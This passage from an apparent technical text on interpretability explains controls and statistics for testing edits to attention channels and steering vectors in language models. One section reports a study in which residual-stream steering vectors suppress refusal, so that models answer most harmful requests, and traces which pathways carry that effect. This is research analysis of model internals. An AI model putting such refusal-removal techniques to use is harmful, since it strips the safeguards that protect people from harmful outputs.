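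The slope of a fitted line, as used in the cross-effect matrix, summarises such a sweep compactly but can miss damage. Suppose a behaviour scores 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.6 at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Steering in either direction lowers the score by up to 0.4 points, yet the slope is exactly zero. Loss of general ability may well follow this pattern, because pushing an activation too far either way can harm a model. Ong and colleagues tested for curvature only where the slope was already significant, and found it small there. Comparing the score at each strength with the score at zero, as well as fitting a line, would also catch damage where the slope is not significant.

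A natural sweep multiplies a channel's singular value by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and then by values above 1. If the off-target loss appears only when the multiplier is near zero, while the target behaviour changes steadily, a partial reduction may be enough.

### Detecting small losses

Tests with few questions can miss a small loss of accuracy. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 66 per cent on 1,000 questions, that is 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two such accuracies, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 2.1 points.

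Pairing the answers usually gives a more precise comparison. The original and the edited model answer the same questions, and the experimenter counts the questions that change. If $b$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the loss in accuracy and its standard error are

$$
\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.
$$

Suppose deleting a channel spoils 50 of 1,000 answers and corrects 30, so accuracy falls from 66 to 64 per cent. The paired standard error is 0.9 points, and a change of at least 2 points in either direction would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. If the experimenter ignores the pairing, the calculated probability is about 35 per cent, and the fall no longer appears statistically significant. The edit also changed 80 answers, which can't be seen from the fall in accuracy alone. If the model samples its answers at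 random, some will also change between two runs of the original model, so a second run without the edit shows how many changes to expect from sampling alone.

A claim that an edit has no side effect should come with the smallest loss that the test would probably have detected. For a test at the 5 per cent significance level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real loss, this is about 2.8 standard errors. In the example, it is 2.5 points with pairing and 5.9 without. Detecting a 1-point loss equally reliably would take about 6,300 paired questions if 8 per cent of answers change, or about 35,000 questions for each model without pairing. Luo and colleagues detected the damage from query steering with only 100 maths problems, but editing a single channel will usually do much less damage.

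Repeated answers to one prompt tend to resemble one another, so they can't substitute for more prompts. Ong and colleagues generated 1,920 answers per steering vector but based each test on 96 slopes, one per prompt, which avoids treating answers to the same prompt as independent.

A lack of statistical significance can easily mislead. Goyal and Daumé tested two steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 questions per test, and found that they lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 and 8 points from a starting accuracy of 55 per cent. They report these losses as not significant. An ordinary comparison of two independent accuracies would give p-values of about 0.03 and 0.01, so they must have used a stricter or different test. The uncertainty on the 7-point loss is about 6 points either way, so the true loss could be anywhere from 1 to 13 points, and the result is little evidence that general ability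 survived.

To support a claim of no meaningful loss, the experimenter can choose a tolerance in advance and test whether the loss is smaller than that. A common rule is that the entire 90 per cent confidence interval must lie within the tolerance. In the paired example, the interval runs from a loss of 0.5 points to 3.5 points, so the result would meet a tolerance of 4 points but not 2.

### Testing many behaviours at once

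Testing many behaviours makes false alarms likely. If an edit affects none of 66 behaviours outside the target, and an experimenter tests each at the 5 per cent level, about three will appear to change by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 97 per cent.

Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.076 per cent, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, but it also hides many real effects. Ong and colleagues and Pope and colleagues both use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict. It sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

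$$
p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q ,
$$

then counts the $k$ smallest as real effects. With $q=0.05$, on average no more than about 5 per cent of the effects it reports should be false, as long as the tests are independent or related in certain ways. For Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues made 3,432 tests. Without any correction, about 172 would have come out significant even if steering had no side effects. With it, 1,124 did, of which perhaps 56 are false.

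These corrections reduce false reports of side effects, but they do not help show that an edit is safe, because a stricter threshold makes real side effects easier to miss. An experimenter could test hundreds of behaviours with ten prompts each, correct for all the tests and truthfully report no significant change. The experimenter therefore has to calculate the smallest detectable loss at the corrected threshold. With 66 tests at the strictest threshold, this loss rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 4.2, or from 2.5 points to 3.8 in the paired example.

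## Controls that show whether an effect belongs to the channel

Suppose that deleting the festival channel weakens the link between "pumpkin" and "Halloween", and a sensitive set of tests finds no other change. The channel's label could still be irrelevant, because deleting any channel of that head might have weakened the link just as much. An experimenter can check this by repeating the measurement with a control, which is an intervention that differs from the original only in the property the explanation depends on.

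### Other channels and other heads

The closest control is another channel of the same head. Deleting it acts on the same tokens through the same softmax or output matrix, so if it has an equally large effect, the result comes from disturbing the head. In GPT-2 small, an experimenter can try all 63 alternatives. A channel that is no different from its neighbours has a 1 in 64 chance of showing the largest effect. (This holds only if the experimenter picked the channel before seeing the effects, or repeats the comparison on new texts.)

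The festival head's place-name channel is a particularly good control because the two singular values are almost equal. If the festival label is right, deleting the place-name channel should hardly change the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween".

The amount a deletion removes depends on the text as well as the singular value, so deleting channels with equal singular values can produce edits of different sizes. If one OV channel writes 8 units on a sentence and another writes 0.5, deleting the first will probably have a larger effect, whatever the two channels mean. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) addresses this problem for sparse autoencoder features by building each control from random features, added one at a time until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as long as that of the features under test. The same procedure would work for OV channels,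 but the control may then have a higher rank than the original edit, so it is worth running an equal-rank control as well.

Editing the channel in the same position in another head, such as the second QK channel of a neighbouring head, tests whether any fairly strong channel would produce the same effect. The other head should be in the same layer, so that the same later layers can respond to both edits.

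Random components, like random directions, can be too weak a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows this with whole heads and MLPs. For each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, the researchers ablated the components that mattered most. On most tasks, this did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But ablating the components chosen for a different task did almost as much damage. The average difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. With individual MLP units, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Attention channels, like MLP units, are smaller than heads, but whether they are as specific to a task is an open question. A channel that matters for some other task is therefore a stricter and more informative control than a random one.

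### Random directions

For steering, the usual control is a random vector of the same length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this control to test a direction that makes a model decline to answer. In a single control run on Qwen3-4B, the random directions had cosines of about 0.02 or less with the real one, and increasing their strength had no systematic effect on how often the model declined.

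Random directions sometimes have sizable effects too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measure of social events in a model's stories by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The direction under test still differed from the random one by at least 18 points each way. An experimenter needs many random directions to estimate how much such effects vary.

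Controls for ablation need more care than controls for steering. In GPT-2 small, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 3.6 per cent of the activation's length. Projecting out a random direction therefore usually removes much less than projecting out one along which activations vary a lot, even though both edits have the same rank.

Even vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match the disturbance itself. (This is a different team from the one behind SKOP.) They measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on unrelated prompts. For a small edit of strength $c$ along a unit vector $v$, the divergence $\kappa$ and the change in a behaviour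 score $s$ are approximately

$$
\kappa\approx\tfrac12 c^2\,v^\top F v,\qquad
\Delta s\approx c\,v^\top\nabla s=\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^\top\nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}},
$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If $v^\top Fv$ is four times as large for the control, the control needs only half the strength to cause the same disturbance. Matching has a cost, though. It gives both vectors the same overall effect on unrelated prompts, so the comparison can no longer show that one of them has smaller side effects there.

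Luo, Liang and Xuan steered Qwen3-14B at one layer to make it less likely to agree with users' mistakes. None of 320 random directions worked as well as the real vector, but on average they produced 26.5 per cent of its effect. The researchers also tried directions built in two other ways, and many of these directions partly overlapped with the real vector. The table groups all 960 directions by their cosine similarity with the real vector.

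| Average cosine with the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector that beats random directions is clearly related to the behaviour, but a rather different vector might work nearly as well. An attention channel can detect a feature perfectly and still point 37 degrees away from it. Comparing the channel with the head's other channels cannot reveal this error, because their vectors are all at right angles to the one under test. Tilting the channel's own vector by known angles would show how much the exact direction matters. The table covers only one behaviour in one model, and its groups mix directions built in different ways.

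When researchers compute a vector from pairs of contrasting texts, they can make a control by shuffling the labels, which means swapping the two texts in a random half of the pairs and computing the vector again. Luo, Liang and Xuan found that a quarter of these shuffled vectors had cosines above 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.8. A vector can therefore fail this comparison because the control is too similar to it. This control can't be used for an attention channel, which comes from the weights and has no labels to shuffle.

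Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used all three kinds of control (equal length, shuffled labels and equal KL divergence) on four models and seven behaviours. The real vectors did much better than any of the controls. Like Luo, Liang and Xuan, Raj steered the residual stream rather than single channels.

A control also has to be used in the final comparison. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) audited its own work and found that one check, meant to require both a 25-point swing in behaviour and a larger effect than random directions, had applied only the first requirement. The audit changed none of the reported numbers, but it shows how easily a paper can list a control without using it.

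### The opposite sign and graded strength

General damage tends to look the same whichever way an experimenter pushes an activation. A meaningful direction should instead have opposite effects when added and subtracted. If $f(c)$ is the change in behaviour at strength $c$, the two parts are

$$
\text{part that reverses}=\frac{f(c)-f(-c)}{2},\qquad
\text{part that does not}=\frac{f(c)+f(-c)}{2}.
$$

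In the Qwen experiment, the real vector changed the score by 4.23 and its exact opposite changed it by −3.90, so 4.07 of the effect reverses with the vector's sign and 0.17 does not. The average effect of random directions was 1.12. A random direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so the parts that reverse should cancel in that average and leave the general effect of disturbing the model.

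Doubling a channel's singular value is close to the opposite of deleting the channel. If deleting the festival channel lowers the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", doubling its singular value should raise that attention, though perhaps by less if it is already near 100 per cent. A one-sided result is not always a failure, because the output of an MLP unit that responds only above some threshold may not change when its input is pushed down from zero. Similar damage from deleting and doubling is a stronger reason to doubt that the effect belongs to the channel.

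Testing an intervention at several strengths shows how its effect grows. An effect that increases steadily from small edits upwards is hard to attribute to the model breaking down, but one that appears only at an extreme strength could come from putting the model in an unnatural state.

Experimenters should fix the layer and strength before the final comparison, because choosing the best-looking setting favours the channel over its controls. Raj tried nine strengths from −2 to 2, chose one for each behaviour and direction, and then tested it on new data. The gains in behaviour held up well on the new data (rank correlation 0.945). But when the chosen settings had to keep losses on three ability tests within 1 percentage point, only 37.5 per cent met both that limit and the behavioural test on new questions. With a 3-point limit, 72.7 per cent did.

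### Inputs on which the channel should be silent

Another control applies the same intervention to a different text. Deleting the festival channel, for example, should not change the output on a text about invoices. If the channel's reading on a text is exactly zero, the deletion removes nothing, so any change in the output must come from a mistake in the code. The useful texts are those where the channel should be inactive according to its label but may in fact be active.

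*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) tests the code directly. Each real patch comes with one patch for the wrong operation, 32 random patches of the same length, and four patches that should have no effect, such as replacing an activation with itself.

Steering needs tests on silent inputs even more, because it adds the vector whatever the text contains. Luo, Liang and Xuan wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who had the fact wrong and one with a user who had it right. A vector that makes a model stick to the facts should raise scores when the user is wrong and leave them unchanged when the user is right. Across two models and two scoring methods, scores rose for mistaken users in all four combinations but fell for correct users in three. That drop, which tests on mistaken users alone would have missed, is what we would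 expect if the vector simply made the model contradict people.

### Necessity and sufficiency

These controls show whether an effect is specific to a channel, but not whether the channel is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Deleting the channel tests whether it is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, an experimenter starts from a run in which the behaviour is absent, restores only the channel's activity from a normal run, and checks whether the behaviour returns.

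The two tests can disagree:

| | Each of two channels can do the whole job | The job needs both channels |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one | The behaviour stays | The behaviour disappears |
| Remove both, then restore one | The behaviour returns | The behaviour stays absent |

In the first column, each channel is sufficient and neither is necessary. Self-repair produces this pattern in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating three name mover heads lowers the score gap between the two names, which starts at 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. The model uses those three heads in normal operation, even though they nearly fail the test of necessity.

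A channel can pass the test of sufficiency without being the only route to a behaviour. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often patch some components, see the behaviour change, and call those components "the mechanism", although other routes might work equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that both results also depend on the kind of ablation and on the texts.

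The strictest test of sufficiency removes everything except the proposed components. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) did this in a protein model by setting every component outside the circuit to zero. A single attention channel could hardly pass this test, because it depends on earlier components for its input and on later ones to carry its output. A more reasonable version removes only the other channels in the same head.

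### The inhibition channel in GPT-2 small

Merullo and colleagues ran the first experiments on single channels and included several of these controls. They used two-name sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The name mover they studied is head 9 of layer 9 (written 9.9). Four inhibition heads in earlier layers (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) stop it from attending to John.

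The researchers measured this with an inhibition score, the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The score is 1 when all the attention goes to Mary, 0 when both names get the same amount, and −1 when all of it goes to John.

The researchers first used the weights to find the OV channels that the mover head reads most strongly. A third number after the head's label identifies the channel, counting from zero in order of singular value, so 8.6.2 is the third channel of head 8.6. Channel 8.6.2's coupling to the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for that head. The researchers then deleted the inhibition heads' channels one at a time. Deleting the most strongly coupled channel lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 per cent, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. In each head, the effect was largely limited to one or two channels,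 as the same-head control requires.

Channel 8.3.0, from another head in layer 8, is a control. It is coupled to the mover head at least as strongly as any channel in an earlier head, but deleting it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. By comparison, 7 to 14 per cent of the average score of about 0.7 is roughly 0.05 to 0.10. Strong coupling to the mover head is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

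Each deletion had only a modest effect, which makes sense if four heads contribute to the same function. In a partial test of sufficiency, Merullo and colleagues kept only the chosen channel in each inhibition head. The score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so four of the 256 channels preserved over 40 per cent of it. Keeping each head's strongest channel instead left a score of 0.04, so large singular values alone do not explain the result.

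Channel 8.10.1 appears to encode a position in the text, not a person or a grammatical role. The researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the channel's output direction and tested 200 sentences, half with the recipient's name first and half with the giver's. Scaling in one direction made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and scaling in the other made it avoid the second. If the researchers had tested only sentences with the giver first, they could easily have concluded that the channel marks the giver.

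This experiment covers both signs and a range of strengths. Random heads and channels with other functions did not produce the same switch, although scaling 8.3.0 changed the inhibition score somewhat. The reversal between the two sentence orders is therefore better evidence than a change in the score alone.

Attention is only an intermediate step, so Merullo and colleagues also checked the model's answers. Patching the inhibition channels between sentences that differed only slightly removed 97.5 per cent of the score gap between the names and switched 35 per cent of the answers. A patch can work through a dormant direction, but this one is less likely to have done so because the channels are derived from the weights and their activity separates the two name orders on normal sentences.

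The researchers then used the channels to improve the model's recall of lists. Each prompt named several objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and left the model to supply the missing one. They set three inhibition channels to values that depended on the position of the correct answer. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64 to 86 per cent. With eight, it reached about 51 per cent, similar to the unedited model's accuracy with four objects.

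The gain of more than 20 points came from an intervention that used the position of the correct answer, which would be unknown in practice. It shows that the channels can direct the mover head to a chosen item, but not that the edited model is better at working out which item is missing. The researchers also searched 21 values for each of the three channels, or 9,261 combinations. A fair control would run the same search on three random channels, also using the correct answer's position, but they report no such comparison.

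They did not test the deletions on unrelated text either. They did look at where the inhibition heads attend in ordinary web text, and found them most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition, such as after "serotonin, dopamine, and". An obvious side effect to look for is therefore repeated list items. The experiments tie the channels closely to inhibition, but without that measurement we learn little about what else deleting them would change.

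Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160M. Adding it to the weights of earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition, so the evidence does not come from GPT-2 alone.

### Brackets and the place of an intervention

The same directions can appear useless at one point in a network and essential at another. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, a model must identify the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and the main model's residual stream had 64 dimensions.

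In the main model, the second-layer head gave at least about 98 per cent of its attention to the top of the stack. In four models trained on harder sequences, blocking the link to the top of the stack lowered accuracy on widely separated brackets by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. The random control is weak because it leaves nearly all the attention on the top of the stack. Still, a loss of 97 points leaves little doubt that these models need the link.

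Sharma and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple models that predict a property from an activation. The probes could partly recover how many brackets were open and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. A property is decodable if a probe can recover it, but the model may never use it. To test whether the model uses distance, the researchers removed the distance probe's directions from the residual stream and compared the damage with that from removing random directions.

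| Directions removed, out of 64 | Loss of accuracy, probe's directions (points) | Loss of accuracy, random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Here the random control supports the negative result in the first row, because it shows that the test could easily have detected damage from removing two directions. The results probably differ because a random plane overlaps slightly with every direction the model depends on, while the probe's directions mostly avoid them. But the comparison matches only the number of directions removed, so part of the difference may come from how much of the activation each removal took away.

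Sharma and colleagues got a very different result when they removed the same probe's directions from the second layer's queries and keys. Attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 when they removed 8, 16 and 32 directions, respectively. Keeping only those directions was also harmful, so they describe the directions as necessary but not sufficient for directing attention.

The order of the computation may explain the contrast. The researchers trained the probes on the last layer's output and apparently removed the directions from the stream at the same point. No attention step comes after that point, so the removal could change the final prediction but not where the head attended, even if the model had used the distance information earlier.

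The edit to the queries also removes more than the probe's directions. Let $P$ project a stream vector $h$ onto those directions, and let $P_B$ project a query onto the directions into which $W_Q$ turns them. Then

$$
(I-P_B)\,W_Q h=(I-P_B)\,W_Q(I-P)\,h .
$$

The right-hand side first removes the probe's directions from the stream, as before, and then removes anything else that $W_Q$ maps onto the same query directions. The second step can remove information unrelated to distance. Deleting a QK channel along its own singular vector avoids this because it removes exactly one term from the score.

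Sharma and colleagues report no random control for the queries and keys. With one head per layer, the queries presumably also have 64 numbers, so removing 32 directions removes half of them. Removing eight random directions from the stream lowered accuracy by almost 50 points, so random removals from the queries and keys might also cut attention sharply. The result suggests that the head uses the probe's directions, but it is weaker evidence than the numbers make it seem. It also covers only attention, and the researchers do not report how much these removals lower accuracy.

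They used activation patching to test sufficiency. In each sequence, they changed an opening bracket so that the model closed it wrongly, then restored the original stream vector at the closing position. Restoring it before the second layer's attention had essentially no effect, and restoring it afterwards corrected every answer. As the researchers note, the second result was inevitable, because after the last attention step the model computes its answer entirely from that vector. The first result is informative because it shows that the first layer had not already brought the necessary information to that position.

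One model trained from a different random start did this work in the first layer instead. There was a similar exception among four small models trained to match verbs to their subjects. Blocking the link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of them, but in the fourth the link had to be blocked in both layers. A component that is necessary in one model may therefore be unnecessary in another trained on the same task.

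Sharma and colleagues conclude that decodability does not imply causal use, and Joshi and colleagues list inferring one from the other among the common gaps between evidence and claims. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half used wording that readers could take as stronger than the method supported. The bracket results support Sharma and colleagues' conclusion, but they also show that an intervention in one place cannot establish that a model never uses some information. For example, if a probe can read festival information at "pumpkin", an experimenter who wants to show that the model doesn't use that information has to remove it before the layers that might read it.

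## Testing whether the effect follows the path the explanation names

A channel can pass all of these controls and still affect the output by a route that its explanation leaves out. According to the explanation of the festival channel, the channel makes "pumpkin" attend to "Halloween", the head copies Halloween-related meaning to "pumpkin", and later components use that meaning to predict what comes next. But deleting the channel also sends the lost attention to other words, and the output might change for that reason instead. An experimenter can test this by predicting what should happen at each step and then blocking the steps one at a time.

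### Predictions for each step

| Step | Prediction if the festival explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Deleting the channel matters only when a festival word follows a matching month or holiday |
| Attention | "Pumpkin" attends less to "Halloween", and the other tokens gain in proportion to the attention they had |
| Reader | Some later component responds to the missing Halloween information at "pumpkin" |
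| Output | "Costume" becomes less likely in the text that follows, and "soup" perhaps more likely |
| Unchanged | Links between places, and recipes that mention pumpkins but no holiday |

The recipe is a useful test because the channel's query side still responds strongly to "pumpkin" there. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a similar case in components from a different way of splitting the weights. One query component responds strongly to forms of the verb "to be" but has no causal importance on some of those words. It can affect attention only if an earlier token contains something it matches. A label based only on the words that activate the query side would therefore predict effects in the wrong places.

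### Freezing one route

To block a route, an experimenter runs the model on the same text with and without the edit, saves an activation $a$ from the unedited run, and puts it back into the edited run. Any effect that remains must have travelled by another route. The opposite test puts $a$ from the edited run into the unedited one, so that only this route carries the change. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) gives the standard formulas for comparing two inputs. With an edit in place of the second input, they become

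$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(\text{edited})-Y(\text{unedited}),\\
\text{other routes} &= Y(\text{edited},\,a\leftarrow a_{\text{unedited}})-Y(\text{unedited}),\\
\text{this route alone} &= Y(\text{unedited},\,a\leftarrow a_{\text{edited}})-Y(\text{unedited}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last two need not add up to the total. Suppose an edit reaches the output by two routes, and each route alone changes a score by 1.

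| | Routes that reinforce each other | Routes that duplicate each other |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes change | 3 | 1 |
| Named route frozen | 1 | 1 |
| Only the named route changes | 1 | 1 |

Freezing the named route removes two-thirds of the effect in the first column and none in the second, even though the route acting alone has the same effect in both. So if freezing a route changes nothing, the route isn't needed for the effect, but it may still be able to carry it.

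Some freezes are uninformative by construction. Deleting a QK channel changes nothing except its head's attention weights, so restoring those weights always undoes the whole effect. This checks the code but not the explanation. A better test divides the change in the head's output among its OV channels. If the deletion changes the attention weights by $\Delta A_{ts}$, the output at token $t$ changes by

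$$
\Delta\text{out}_t=\sum_j \omega_j\,o_j\sum_s \Delta A_{ts}\,(v_j^\top h_s).
$$

According to the labels, the festival head's first two OV channels carry the holiday information. If so, holding those two terms at their original values should remove most of the effect on the output, and letting only those two change should reproduce most of it.

The next step is to find the component that reads the change. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) describes how to patch a single link between two components. If an earlier head normally writes $a$ and would write $a^*$ after the edit, the experimenter replaces one later component's input $x$ with $x-a+a^*$, before normalisation, and leaves every other component's input alone. Repeating this for each candidate reader shows which ones pass the change on.

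### Refusal steering with frozen attention

In the clearest recent freezing experiment, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (*What Drives Representation Steering?*, 2026) studied steering vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop it from refusing. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added the vector to the whole residual stream at one layer, for every token, so the experiment doesn't test single channels.

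To freeze attention, they ran the model twice for each new word. They saved every head's attention weights from the first run, which had no steering vector, and reused them in the second run, with the vector added. They froze the value vectors in the same way. In two narrower tests, they subtracted the vector itself from the input used to compute the heads' values, or from the input to the MLPs, and left everything else steered. The table shows averages over the three models, each tested on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests.

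| Part blocked | Harmless requests answered when steering towards refusal | Harmful requests answered when steering against refusal | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 83% | – |
| Attention weights | 8% | 71% | 8.8 points |
| Values | 68% | 21% | 64.0 points |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 48% | 35% | 47.0 points |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 48% | 39% | 45.2 points |

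Most of the effect went through the value pathway, and changes in attention were mostly unnecessary. The losses add up to more than 100 points because the routes interact and the value tests overlap. Freezing attention still caused a loss of up to 15 points, with the largest loss on harmful requests in Llama. The unsteered run also received the words the steered model had already written, so the freeze did not block changes in attention caused by those words.

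The algebra of a head helps to explain the result. Suppose the steering vector is $r$, with strength $\alpha$. Ignoring normalisation and changes made by earlier components, a later head writes

$$
\sum_s A_{ts}W_OW_V(h_s+\alpha r)=\sum_s A_{ts}W_OW_Vh_s+\alpha\,W_OW_V r .
$$

As with value steering, the last term is the same whatever the head attends to, so freezing the attention weights does not remove it. Cheng and colleagues call $W_OW_Vr$ the head's steering value vector. In several heads, it raised the scores of words such as "forbidden" even when the original steering vector did not correspond to any meaningful words.

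The same term can be divided among the OV channels:

$$
W_OW_Vr=\sum_j \omega_j\,(v_j^\top r)\,o_j .
$$

An experimenter could therefore block one channel's share by removing only $v_j^\top r$ from what that head reads. Cheng and colleagues did not test individual channels, but doing so would show whether the refusal effect passes through a few channels or many.

These findings are compatible with query steering, which acts on a head only through its attention weights. A residual-stream vector can also act through other routes, and for refusal those routes were enough. The experiments also differ in their vectors and target behaviours. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, at one layer per model, and note that other concepts may work differently.

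They also measured only the target effect. Attention could contribute little to refusal and still cause much of the damage to other abilities, as it seems to in query steering. Repeating the freeze on school maths problems would test this. If freezing attention restored the model's accuracy but kept most of the steering effect, that would show that the side effect and the target effect take different routes.

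Knowing the path a steering effect takes gives little help in choosing a vector. Cheng and colleagues traced the effect through the links between components and found that about 10 per cent of the links recovered 85 per cent of it. Random sets of links twice that size recovered less than 10 per cent. Vectors trained by three different methods acted through largely the same links, although the cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. Two vectors can therefore affect refusal through the same path and still differ enough in direction to have different side effects.

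### Tracing what makes a head attend

Freezing tests a proposed route, while attention-causal communication finds candidate routes by tracing one attention weight back to the earlier components that caused it. Franco and Crovella showed in 2024 that small parts of the residual stream have causal effects on attention in GPT-2. They turned this into a tracing method in 2025, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces an improved version, ACC++.

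Since the residual stream is a sum, the vector at the attending token can be written as $h_t=\sum_m a_m$, where $a_m$ is what component $m$ wrote, with the normalisation divisor held fixed. The score between two tokens, before the division by $\sqrt{d'}$, is then

$$
\sum_m\sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top a_m)(k_i^\top h_s).
$$

Each term is what one earlier component contributes through one QK channel. ACC++ estimates how much each of these signals raises the attention weight, then removes them in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. It does the same on the key side. Repeating the procedure for the heads that wrote the important signals gives a map of the route through the model. (For rotary models, ACC++ puts the rotation into the token vectors instead of the weights. The channels stay the same, but their readings depend on position.)

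ACC++ chooses components and directions together and recomputes the real attention weight after each removal, whereas the 2025 version chose them separately and used a linear approximation to the softmax. On sentences with two names, the average map shrank from 7,086 links to 215 for Gemma-2 2B, and from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 small. Across the three tasks tested, most signals used a single QK channel, which makes this one of the few path-tracing results at the level of individual channels.

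A short list of signals may be incomplete. Suppose four signals each add 1 to a token's score, and its only competitor has a score of 0. The token gets 98 per cent of the attention. With a threshold of 80 per cent, ACC++ would stop after removing three signals, when the weight has fallen to 73 per cent. The fourth signal would not appear in the map, although it is just as important as the others. The removal test also measures the effect on attention, not on the final answer. In a separate test, removing subsets of the signals often affected performance on the two-name task too, with little change to the residual stream as a whole.

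An automatic labelling tool described 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B well enough to pass a statistical test. The signals also varied between texts. In GPT-2, the maps depended on the order of the names. When the researchers translated the task, the models reused many of the same heads but often sent them different signals. So a route traced through the festival head in English might use a different channel of that head in French.

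### Routes to long answers

Most path tests measure the score of one next word, but no single word shows whether a model is writing in verse. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extend patching to whole answers. They ask a model the same question with an instruction to answer in prose and then in verse, and save both answers. Next, they run it on the prose prompt with one head's output replaced by its output on the verse prompt. The head's score is

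$$
\log P(\text{verse answer})-\log P(\text{prose answer}),
$$

with both probabilities computed in the patched run. (A true effect would also subtract the same difference without the patch. That amount is the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking.)

To test the ranking, they steered the top heads in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters towards verse, towards refusal and away from flattery. Another model judged the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it received the highest mark for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of heads, the success rate was 40 per cent with heads chosen by patching, 34 per cent with heads chosen by linear probes and 27 per cent with random heads. Heads chosen by zero ablation did no better than random ones, at 26 per cent. Apparently, changing a head that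 a model needs for an answer does not always produce that answer.

These averages include many poor settings. With the best settings, steering no more than 5 per cent of heads succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time in all but one combination of model and task. Success on new datasets was lower, at 10 to 30 per cent for reducing flattery, 40 to 80 per cent for refusal and 20 to 80 per cent for verse. Steering every head sometimes worked equally well, so successful steering does not by itself show that the experimenter has found the right path. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested whole heads, but the same score would work for patches to one OV channel.

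The path an explanation names can also run through a property of the answer, such as confidence, instead of a component. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) investigates why steering changes how often a model declines to answer. Steering might shift confidence from the option of declining to the other options, or it might change the confidence threshold at which the model declines. The study varies the steering strength and separates these two possibilities statistically. This is a weaker test than a freeze, because something else could affect both the model's confidence and its choice.

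### Swapping one piece of information

An interchange intervention tests what an activation represents by copying it from one run to another and predicting the exact new answer. For example, a network might see four symbols and have to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. For A A B C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. For D E F F, the first pair doesn't match. If some activation stores whether the first pair matches, copying it from the second run into the first should change the answer to yes, because the network would now treat neither pair as matching. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

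Swapping between normal inputs is a more demanding test than ablation, where the only prediction is that something will get worse. It also tests a different claim from steering. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that steering may act through a dormant direction, which these swaps cannot reveal.

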